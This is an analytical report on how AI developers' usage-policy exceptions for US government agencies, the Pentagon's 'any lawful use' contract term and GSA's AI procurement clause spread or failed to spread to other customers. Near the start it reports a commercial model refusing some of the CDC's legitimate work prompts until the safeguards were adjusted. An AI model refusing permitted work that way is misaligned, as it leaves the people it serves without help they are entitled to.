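The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was the civilian agency using the commercial model. In 2025 the model refused some of the CDC's prompts. The refusals appear in the court's order because the government's lawyers repeatedly raised them during the lawsuit.

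The order does not describe the prompts. Questions about dangerous pathogens are the most likely candidates, because a disease expert and a would-be bioterrorist may need similar information. Without information about the user, a model or filter has to treat both the same way. The commercial safeguards may have been working as Anthropic intended, but they did not suit this customer.

Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with other companies and the government to make the model usable "in a manner appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise". The fix apparently took some time, since an Anthropic email from contract talks the following winter called the issue "almost resolved". The district court found no sign that the CDC suspected bad intentions or was unhappy with the result.

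Whether the concession could spread to other customers depends on how Anthropic made it, which isn't public. If Anthropic exempted the CDC's account from a filter, the concession would have stayed with the CDC, but if one of the other companies changed a setting on a shared platform, some of its other customers may have received the change too. The reference to the CDC's mission and expertise fits an exemption for one customer better, but it isn't conclusive.

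The CDC case shows that by 2025 Anthropic was adjusting safeguards for agencies outside defence and intelligence. The timing does not show that the CDC benefited from the intelligence agencies' deal. A health agency has reason to complain if its software refuses to discuss its work, and Anthropic has reason to help even without a precedent.

### Law enforcement contractors

Contractors that wanted to use Claude for work with law enforcement agencies were less successful. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, citing a Semafor report from September 2025, said that agencies felt stifled by the usage policy and that the Trump administration was angry at Anthropic for not permitting surveillance. This evidence is second-hand, but it is consistent with the published rules.

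Anthropic had introduced new wording on law enforcement that same month. When it announced the wording in August, it said that the old list of exceptions had confused people and that the update did not change what was allowed. Its June 2024 policy largely supports this, since it already prohibited "any official local, state or national law enforcement application" outside a short list of permitted ones.

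This was an obvious case where the intelligence exception could have spread. US intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and Anthropic described the exception publicly on its website, so a police contractor had a good precedent to cite. The contractor could also have argued that being a private firm didn't rule it out, since Anthropic gave special terms to the companies whose platforms served the Pentagon. Anthropic seems to have refused because of the proposed use. It apparently distinguished between analysing foreign intelligence and monitoring people domestically, and a few months later it defended much the same distinction against the Pentagon.

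### What ordinary customers received

Anthropic's public rules on surveillance, hacking and weapons became stricter in most respects, which suggests that the permissions it gave government agencies did not spread to its public policy.

Anthropic's public policy has become stricter since June 2024, while government agencies have gained more permissions. In June 2024 the policy prohibited tracking a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication" without consent. The November 2026 version adds movements, online activities and associations, and also prohibits improving surveillance tools that others will use. The rules on hacking have grown from two general prohibitions into a long list that includes malware, denial-of-service attacks and tools for intercepting communications. Security researchers may test a system if its owner agrees, and Anthropic offers vetted researchers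 adjusted safeguards. But the target of a military cyber operation does not agree to it, so the public policy has no equivalent to the Pentagon's permission.

A small change to the weapons wording in June 2024 probably did not spread from a government concession. The 2023 policy prohibited using Claude to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons", and the June 2024 version omits "utilize". That version also contains the government clause, but the exception Anthropic announced that month did not let agencies use Claude for weapons, so no known concession explains the change. The announcement also described the general policy as restricting "the design or use of weapons", which suggests the omission was careless drafting. The November 2026 policy has no such gap because it explicitly prohibits software for targeting and fire control.

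Anthropic's rules on law enforcement are the most likely case of a real loosening. The 2023 and June 2024 policies prohibited all but a few law enforcement applications. The November 2026 policy prohibits only particular uses and any law enforcement application that impairs civil liberties. For example, the June 2024 policy did not list legal research by a police force as a permitted use, but the current policy expressly allows it. Anthropic had already stopped limiting the listed exceptions to American organisations in 2024.

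Other parts of the same section became stricter. In 2024 the explicit ban on criminal justice decisions gave parole and sentencing as examples. It now also covers decisions to investigate, charge or arrest someone. No known private deal with a police force could have served as the model for these changes, and in September 2025 Anthropic was still turning down contractors in this field. Anthropic's explanation that it wanted clearer rules is more convincing here than in OpenAI's case, because the new text does not remove a whole category of prohibition.

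The policy comparison is therefore fairly strong evidence that the government exceptions have not spread to other customers, at least in the written rules. It cannot show whether the commercial models now refuse fewer requests, or whether Anthropic has quietly made exceptions for large companies.

### Who judges the exceptions

Some tailoring is hard to avoid. Anthropic knows very little about the millions of people its public policy covers, whereas a government agency has a legal mandate, trained staff and, at least in principle, overseers. With a single set of rules, Anthropic would have to either let everyone analyse intercepted messages or stop an intelligence agency from using Claude to look for signs of an attack. The CDC's experience shows that a uniform default can cause problems even when nobody wants to spy on anyone. An exception in a contract also leaves the public rule in place,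 unlike OpenAI's deletion in 2024.

The clause's weakness is the phrase "in Anthropic's judgment". ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a commercial analysis, objects that the clause creates a "two-tiered system" with Anthropic as "the sole judge of adequacy". That is a fair description, since the clause does not define "adequate" or provide for an outside review. Anthropic need not publish the terms or tell other customers that it has agreed to them. Only a lawsuit confirmed that the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations.

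It is also difficult for Anthropic to discover that an exception was a mistake. In June 2024 it promised to evaluate its government partnerships and their impacts regularly. But in the Pentagon's case it can neither directly observe how people use the model nor read the risk scores, so any evaluation has to rely heavily on what the Pentagon chooses to disclose. There may be good reasons for this, since the prompts can be secret.

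Commercial interest could also distort the judgement, since the Pentagon was a valuable customer. Anthropic refused to give up the last two prohibitions, which suggests there were limits to what it would approve even for a large customer, but by then it had offered to give up most of the others.

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic having any say in the matter. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying it would not "let any one company dictate a new set of policies" beyond what Congress has passed. Anthropic replied that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI could analyse information about Americans on a large scale, and that the company knew the limits of its own model.

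Michael's argument is weaker if the Pentagon can easily buy from someone else, because a supplier's terms bind only those who accept them. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. But according to Anthropic's complaint, in early 2026 Claude was the only leading AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Until the Pentagon had a replacement, Anthropic's judgement of what was adequate limited what the military could lawfully do with the most advanced AI on those systems.

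## The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term and its suppliers

In early 2026 the Pentagon depended on Anthropic for advanced AI on its classified systems but disliked Anthropic's restrictions. It wrote its own term, "any lawful use", and set out to put it in every AI contract. By May, eight companies had agreed to supply AI for classified networks on roughly those terms, while Anthropic had refused. The case shows how one buyer's demand can reach competing developers, but it is harder to tell whether the developers were following each other or giving way separately to the same customer.

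### The order of 9 January 2026

The order to use the term came in an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued as a memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the department's head of acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

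The Pentagon had already made this demand of Anthropic in autumn 2025, when the two were discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant for the department's three million military and civilian staff. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Including contractors would have extended the concession to companies that had never bargained with Anthropic. For instance, a subcontractor writing maintenance software for the air force could have worked under the Pentagon's permissions instead of Anthropic's public usage policy.

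Hegseth's memorandum also made suppliers easier to replace. He ordered officials to build systems whose parts other companies can swap without the main contractor's help. He wanted new models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. The 30-day rule could affect other customers. Training and testing a separate military version takes time, so a developer trying to meet the deadline may prefer to deliver its general model with looser filters, or to make the general model itself more acceptable to the military. No developer is publicly known to have changed its general model for this reason.

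### Eight companies accept

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made its deal before Anthropic's refusal. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren (2026) cites news from 23 February that xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok model in classified systems. The next day Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them.

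Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The district court later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the government would be treating Anthropic as essential to national security if it invoked the Act and as a danger if it applied the label.

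Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced the label. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day and amended it on 2 March. Google reached one in April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection. Reflection had still not publicly released an AI model when Warren wrote her letter two months later.

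Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer to agreement than their public quarrel suggested. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded draft contract language from December to March. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two remaining prohibitions. The court treated this as an offer of flexibility, but Michael described it as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Commanders would understandably not want to call a supplier during an operation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei again about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

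### Comparing the terms

OpenAI published the main clauses of its deal in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google's terms are known mostly from press reports, including Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Little is public about the other six companies' terms beyond the Pentagon's phrase "lawful operational use". In July, Warren was still asking Hegseth whether the eight contracts were identical.

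| | Anthropic, before the break | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Listed activities, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations | All lawful purposes | All lawful uses |
| Stated limits | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | No deliberate surveillance of Americans; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | Google cites similar limits, which critics call non-binding |
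| Control of filters | Anthropic had none after deployment | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google reportedly adjusts them at the government's request |
| Who can check use | The Pentagon | OpenAI says it can, through its cloud and cleared staff | Not public |

OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Warren notes that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the Pentagon decides that a commander's advance approval of a mission is enough, OpenAI's clause may not forbid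 much of what the system does afterwards. Anthropic's prohibition did not depend on the Pentagon's own policy in this way.

OpenAI relies on its technical set-up to fill the gap. It supplies the model only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. The cloud-only limit is a real obstacle for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less of an obstacle for a system in which a model in a data centre picks targets and sends them to weapons in the field. For that kind of system, OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers and staff.

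OpenAI also says that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not widen its permissions by rewriting them. The published wording best supports this claim for Directive 3000.09, which it cites by date (25 January 2023). Its references to "Department policy" and "applicable law" are undated. The point could soon matter because a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

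The surveillance clause became stricter within days. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with a list of existing laws and orders. The amendment of 2 March says the system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and applies this to personal data bought from commercial sellers. This matters because, as Warren writes, the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' information. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for what intelligence agencies call incidental collection, where Americans' data turns up in a search aimed at someone else. OpenAI also says that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement before using its services.

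The analyst from the earlier examples would therefore get different results from different suppliers. If she works for the NSA and has ten thousand foreign messages, OpenAI's March agreement does not cover her, though Anthropic's terms would have allowed the work. If she works for a military command and wants to track Americans through millions of their messages, both companies' contracts forbid it. Anthropic would probably never have found out if she had done it anyway, whereas OpenAI might catch her because it runs the classifiers itself. If a Google filter stopped her, the Pentagon could reportedly ask Google to adjust it, and the only obstacle would be Google's stated commitments.

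OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It criticised other developers for reducing technical safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. That criticism largely fits the Claude Gov arrangement, because Anthropic could not enforce its contract. But OpenAI agreed to much broader use in return for its technical control, and, as Tillipman pointed out, the value of that control depends on wording the public cannot read.

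Contract documents that The Intercept obtained for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* give some support to OpenAI's account. The 27 February version of the OpenAI document contains a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so the absence proves little. The OpenAI document also lets the company's engineers work alongside military commands. They might notice misuse, but it would be awkward for them to act as inspectors when their job there is to help the customer get more out of the system.

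Google appears to have kept less control than OpenAI. Axios, citing The Information, reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied publicly that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

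OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies. Both OpenAI and Google agreed to the broad permission, but Google apparently did not keep discretion over its filters, which was OpenAI's main protection. Presumably, either the Pentagon did not offer Google the same terms or Google settled for less.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon also wanted to change how OpenAI's models behaved. In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* described a document the government had released in a freedom of information lawsuit. The document lists work that OpenAI would do for the Pentagon, including testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

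OpenAI denies agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft. He said OpenAI had rejected the language and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

There are reasons to be cautious about the denial. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of the contract with the same version number. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and eventually said the document was not the final version. The agreement of 27 February has the same heading about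 mission models, but the government blacked out the text under it.

A mix-up over drafts would explain all this, and government offices do sometimes release the wrong file. If the two sides had signed the clause and later replaced it, the Pentagon's statement would still be true, but OpenAI's would be false, because Evans said the company had "never agreed" to such language. The government promised to release the correct document but did not say when. On either account the Pentagon proposed the clause, so there is good evidence that it wanted those terms but poor evidence about whether it got them.

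Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". This may be an overstatement, because a model could answer nearly every question about military planning and still refuse to help with a nerve agent, and a developer could run filters around it. OpenAI said in February that it would not supply "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models, but that would still allow it to supply a model that refuses less than ChatGPT does.

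By February the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, which Anthropic had trained to refuse less, for almost a year. It therefore had an obvious reason to ask the next supplier for the same thing. But the published wording does not mention Claude, and any military would want a model that does not refuse requests about military subjects. If OpenAI did reject the clause, the episode also shows a developer refusing to make a concession similar to one a competitor had already made.

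### Two rulings on the supply chain label

Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results within a month. The cases could affect what the Pentagon can do to other suppliers that refuse its terms.

The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August the district court held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. The court also rejected Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

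The court still accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. Under its reasoning, a developer that insists on restrictions can lose the contract, but the government may not punish it for speaking out by ruining its other business.

The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law as covering the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, whatever that person's motives. Anthropic had argued that it could not switch Claude off remotely. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

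The majority also saw a practical danger. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. That worry is reasonable but hard to limit to Anthropic, since every developer on the Pentagon's list presumably trains its models to refuse some requests and will replace them with newer versions. Anthropic differed from them by refusing to sign. The majority said the Pentagon excluded it for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI regulation.

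Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government". In her dissent she argued that the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", show that "manipulate" covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not the open enforcement of a restriction. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

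Suppose one of OpenAI's classifiers blocks a lawful operation and the Pentagon wants the classifier removed. OpenAI can point to its "full discretion" under the contract. If the Pentagon couldn't apply the label, the worst likely outcome for OpenAI would be losing the contract. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon might also argue that OpenAI is manipulating a product to deny its use, and exclude OpenAI's models from its contractors' systems. The Pentagon may never try this, and OpenAI could distinguish its case because it accepted the essential term. But the possibility weakens the bargaining position of any developer that wants to refuse such a demand after signing.

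The ruling may be overturned. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

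### Rivalry or government pressure

Government pressure explains the spread of the term better than imitation does. The common cause is a signed order that names the term, covers every AI contract and sets a deadline, so developers could end up with similar contracts without reading each other's. By contrast, a common cause was only a plausible explanation for the changes OpenAI, Meta and Google made to their public rules.

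The pressure also increased over time. Other suppliers could see the effect of the label on Anthropic, which says it has lost billions of dollars in business, Defense News reported. NSPM-11 made the threat more general by directing agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, according to Crowell & Moring.

Fear of the label cannot explain every deal. xAI had its deal before Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, so it probably wanted the business or had no objection to the term. OpenAI publicly opposed the label, and said it signed because the military needs strong models and because it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and AI developers. A company that signed out of fear would be unlikely to say so, but there is no direct evidence that fear motivated OpenAI.

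Rivalry mattered mainly because it gave the Pentagon leverage over Anthropic. As long as Claude was the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified systems, expelling Anthropic would hurt the Pentagon too. xAI's agreement gave Hegseth an alternative, and the next day he told Amodei about other vendors. Officials hoped the later deals would also push Anthropic to drop its objections to the "any lawful use" standard, according to a New York Times report cited by Warren. Each company that accepted the standard made the Pentagon less dependent on those that refused.

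Competition may also explain why Google reportedly gave up control of its filters, even though Hegseth's order had not explicitly required it to. OpenAI had already signed, so Google had to offer the Pentagon terms at least as good. But Google may instead have cared less about this control or bargained badly. Choosing between these explanations would require the contract drafts, which Warren requested.

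Rivalry can also strengthen safeguards. OpenAI advertised its agreement as safer than Anthropic's, and it tightened the surveillance clause three days after signing. It would have had less reason to do either if Anthropic had not just drawn public attention to these limits. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity. Anthropic's refusal probably didn't protect its position at the Pentagon, but it may have strengthened the safeguards in the agreement with the competitor that replaced it.

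The refusal also did not end all government business with Anthropic. In April the company offered government partners its Mythos model, which is especially good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the district court, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. A developer with an unmatched product has some protection against a buyer's standard terms, at least until a competitor catches up.

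OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards the company requires for models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping to make biological weapons. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust those requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

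Under this clause, one company's lapse could lead another to lower its safeguards for all its customers. The conditions make that harder, but the last one is relative, so a developer that promises only to keep stronger safeguards than its weakest competitor can weaken them as that competitor does. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it explained its Pentagon agreement, and most "any lawful use" questions fall outside the framework. But it defended the agreement with a similar comparison, saying that the agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's. The framework requires OpenAI to announce an adjustment, but no known rule requires a developer to tell anyone when it loosens a filter for the Pentagon.

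### The defence bill for 2027

Once a contract allows any lawful use, Congress can restrict that use for all suppliers at once by changing the law. The yearly defence bill is the obvious place to do it. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require military AI and autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or shut them down, and keep records of how they selected targets. It would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons, however, and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology.

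If Congress passed these rules, they would strengthen OpenAI's weapons clause, which applies where the law requires human control. They would also bind the Pentagon when it used Grok or Gemini, even if xAI and Google had not asked for such limits. The draft would do less about surveillance, the other issue on which Anthropic held out. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in several competing proposals from Democratic senators. Limits on surveillance would still depend mostly on what each developer had negotiated.

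According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defense authorization bill by mid-October. The Senate committee's AI rules could still change before the two chambers agree on a final text. Until Congress acts, many of the limits in these contracts come from the Pentagon's own policies, which it can rewrite.

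## The attempt to extend the term to civilian agencies

The Pentagon's order covered only its own contracts. The federal purchasing agency, GSA, proposed similar wording for civilian contracts on 6 March 2026, a week after the government's break with Anthropic. The draft would have required companies that had never dealt with the Pentagon to give the government much the same freedom from usage policies that the Pentagon had demanded of Anthropic. GSA dropped the broad permission in June, and a narrower clause took effect in October.

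### The draft of 6 March

GSA meant the clause for its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of long-term contracts from which agencies place orders. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), GSA planned to add the clause to every existing and new Schedule contract through a single mass update. Sellers would have had 60 days to accept the update, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

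GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) requires the seller to give the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use an AI system for the length of the contract "for any lawful Government purpose". The system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of "discretionary policies" of the seller or its suppliers. GSA added that this did not oblige anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers set during training. So a developer could presumably have kept the refusals it had trained into a model, but not a classifier that enforced its usage policy. GSA did not define "discretionary", but the term probably covers a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens if the developer adopted it by choice.

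The clause would override any conflicting "policies, requirements, terms, conditions, or commercial agreements" of the seller or a supplier. Crowell & Moring point out that these included terms the government had already accepted. JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* describes the draft as a departure, because GSA had tried for about a decade to match commercial software terms.

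An agency and a seller could still agree to revise the licence and the rule on refusals for a particular order. But negotiations usually started from the seller's standard licence, whereas here the seller would have had to bargain to get its restrictions back. Kahan and Klausner's work on inertia in contracts suggests that many sellers would have left the wording alone.

The draft also reached well beyond the companies that sign contracts with GSA. It made the seller responsible for the compliance of any "Service Provider", meaning a company that directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses the AI system. This applied even to AI that the seller only used to do the work, so a consultancy that drafted a report with Claude would have been responsible for Anthropic's compliance. GSA defined "Government" as anyone entitled to buy through it under two sections of federal law, one of which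 opens parts of the Schedules to state and local governments. A city police department that bought an AI tool through the Schedules might have been able to claim the same licence.

There is a reasonable case for a rule like this. A standard term would have spared other agencies a wait like the CDC's before a commercial model would answer their prompts, and most civilian agency uses of AI are far less contentious than military targeting. But the draft gave the same permission to an agency that wants to summarise research as to one that wants to monitor people.

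### A small firm and a large developer

Suppose a firm with twenty employees sells a government department a tool that summarises letters from the public. The tool sends each letter to a large developer's model. The firm accepted the developer's standard terms with a click, including a usage policy that, like Anthropic's, prohibits tracking people's associations without their consent. An investigator at the department loads several thousand letters of complaint and asks which writers know each other and who is organising them. Assume the law allows this.

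Under the March draft, the firm would have promised the department that it could do this. The developer had never permitted such work, so the firm would have granted a wider licence than it held. If the developer's classifier had blocked the request, the firm would have breached its government contract. It could not have relied on the developer's policy, because the clause took precedence over that policy, or blamed the developer, because the clause made the firm responsible for the developer's compliance.

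The developer would have signed no agreement with the government, and its contract with the firm would still have prohibited the request. The firm would therefore have broken its government contract by blocking the investigator, or its contract with the developer by helping. If the firm helped and the developer noticed, the developer could have suspended the firm's account, which would have cut off the firm's private customers as well as the department.

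A firm of twenty people would have had no good options. It could have asked the developer for an exception, but it had little to bargain with. It could have switched to a model with downloadable weights and run it without the developer's filters, but the model had to be American because the draft prohibited foreign AI. Many firms would probably have signed and hoped that nobody at the department asked for anything unusual.

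Contractors described much the same problem when GSA asked for comments on a later draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, explained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most of these companies use or adapt someone else's model and cannot make the provider change its standard terms. The association asked GSA for a safe harbour so that contractors would not be liable when a developer's refusal to cooperate prevented them from complying.

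Every Schedule seller would have received the clause at about the same time, so a large developer would have heard the same request from many of them, probably including cloud companies whose business it could not easily give up. A single small firm would have put almost no pressure on it. The developer could have refused and lost federal sales. More likely, it would have written separate terms for companies that resell to the government, which would have kept most of the concession from private customers. The draft made separate terms easier to write because it required sellers to keep government data apart from other customers' data and reserved any model customised for the government for the government's exclusive use.

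Some of the concession could still have reached banks and insurers through the small firm. If the firm ran all its business through one account and the developer switched off a classifier for that account, the banks and insurers using the same tool would have lost it too. A developer that did not want to handle such accounts individually might have preferred to add an exception for lawful government use to its public policy. The exception would then have applied to every reseller, including those that had not asked for it. The draft could plausibly have changed a developer's terms for everyone, but only if the developer found it too much trouble to keep government work separate.

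### Objections and the June revision

The industry first asked for more time. According to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, GSA extended the comment period by two weeks, to 3 April, and delayed adding the clause to the Schedule. In March, Crowell & Moring had suggested questions for contractors to raise with GSA, such as whether the clause was consistent with the federal rules on buying commercial software and whether contractors could manage the limits on their right to restrict the model's answers.

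GSA published a much-revised version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares it with the March draft, which had met "substantial pushback from industry". The new licence let the government use a model only for the purposes and work set out in the contract or order, and only with its "commercially available features" and functions. The department in the example bought summaries of letters, so the investigator's request would have fallen outside the licence. The department could have written such investigations into its next order, but the firm would have seen this beforehand and could have chosen not to bid.

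It is less clear whether GSA kept the ban on refusals, which Crowell & Moring's comparison does not mention. Even if it did, the narrower licence probably removed most of the ban's force, because a government entitled only to commercially available features would have trouble demanding that a developer switch off the filters its commercial customers get.

GSA also replaced the seller's general responsibility for its suppliers with flow-down clauses, one for each of four roles:

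- the developer, which designs or trains the model or makes it available
- the operator, which hosts and runs it
- the integrator, which configures it for a particular use
- the service provider, which delivers the finished product to the government.

In the example, the large developer trains the model and probably hosts it, while the small firm does the rest. The firm would have needed the developer to accept two of the clauses, so it would still have had to persuade a much larger company to change its terms. GSA also kept the rule that its clause overrode the seller's conflicting terms.

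The firm had to ask for something different, though. The June draft mainly covered who owned government data, who could see it, and whether anyone could train a model on it. Accepting those duties would have given the government more protection without permitting uses that the developer's policy prohibited.

Contractors still objected in August. PSC, an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026). These developers publish their models for anyone to download, and may have no contract with the firms that use them. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, according to *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) in the trade publication FedScoop. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia wrote to GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

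Civil liberties groups concentrated on a different part of the draft, the "unbiased AI principles". A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow these principles, and GSA had written them into the clause. The Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups named this as one of their main concerns. Officials could have used such a vague standard to press a developer to change its model's answers. That would also have let one customer influence a model that others use, though by changing the opinions it expresses rather than its safeguards.

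### The clause that took effect

GSA announced the final version of the clause on 28 September. It issued the clause through a class deviation, which departs from the agency's normal purchasing regulation and can apply before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and could add it to existing contracts at their discretion (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. GSA planned to add it to the Schedule in an update on 6 November (Wiley, 2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

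| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted government use | Any lawful purpose | The contract's purposes, with commercially available features | No reported return to the March wording |
| Conflict with the seller's terms | GSA's clause prevails | GSA's clause prevails | GSA's clause prevails |
| Suppliers | Seller answers for every company behind the AI system | Flow-down clauses for four roles | Flow-down to suppliers that handle government data |
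| AI that the seller uses only internally | Covered | Exempt if incidental to the purchase | Generally exempt |

GSA dropped the four roles, and firms must now pass the clause down to suppliers that receive the data, much as Nvidia had asked. In the example, the developer's cloud service receives the letters, so the developer counts as a supplier and the firm has to pass the clause on to it. A company that only published a model for the firm to download and run would not count. The small firm cannot avoid the clause by calling its product ordinary office software, because GSA now expressly covers document and productivity tools in which AI is a material feature.

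The final clause still overrides any conflicting terms in a developer's terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click. A seller must use "best efforts" when choosing and overseeing its subcontractors, and may have to show written assurances from them. A twenty-person firm probably cannot get such assurances from a developer that does not negotiate. If it can't, it may have to buy the same model through a larger reseller that has them.

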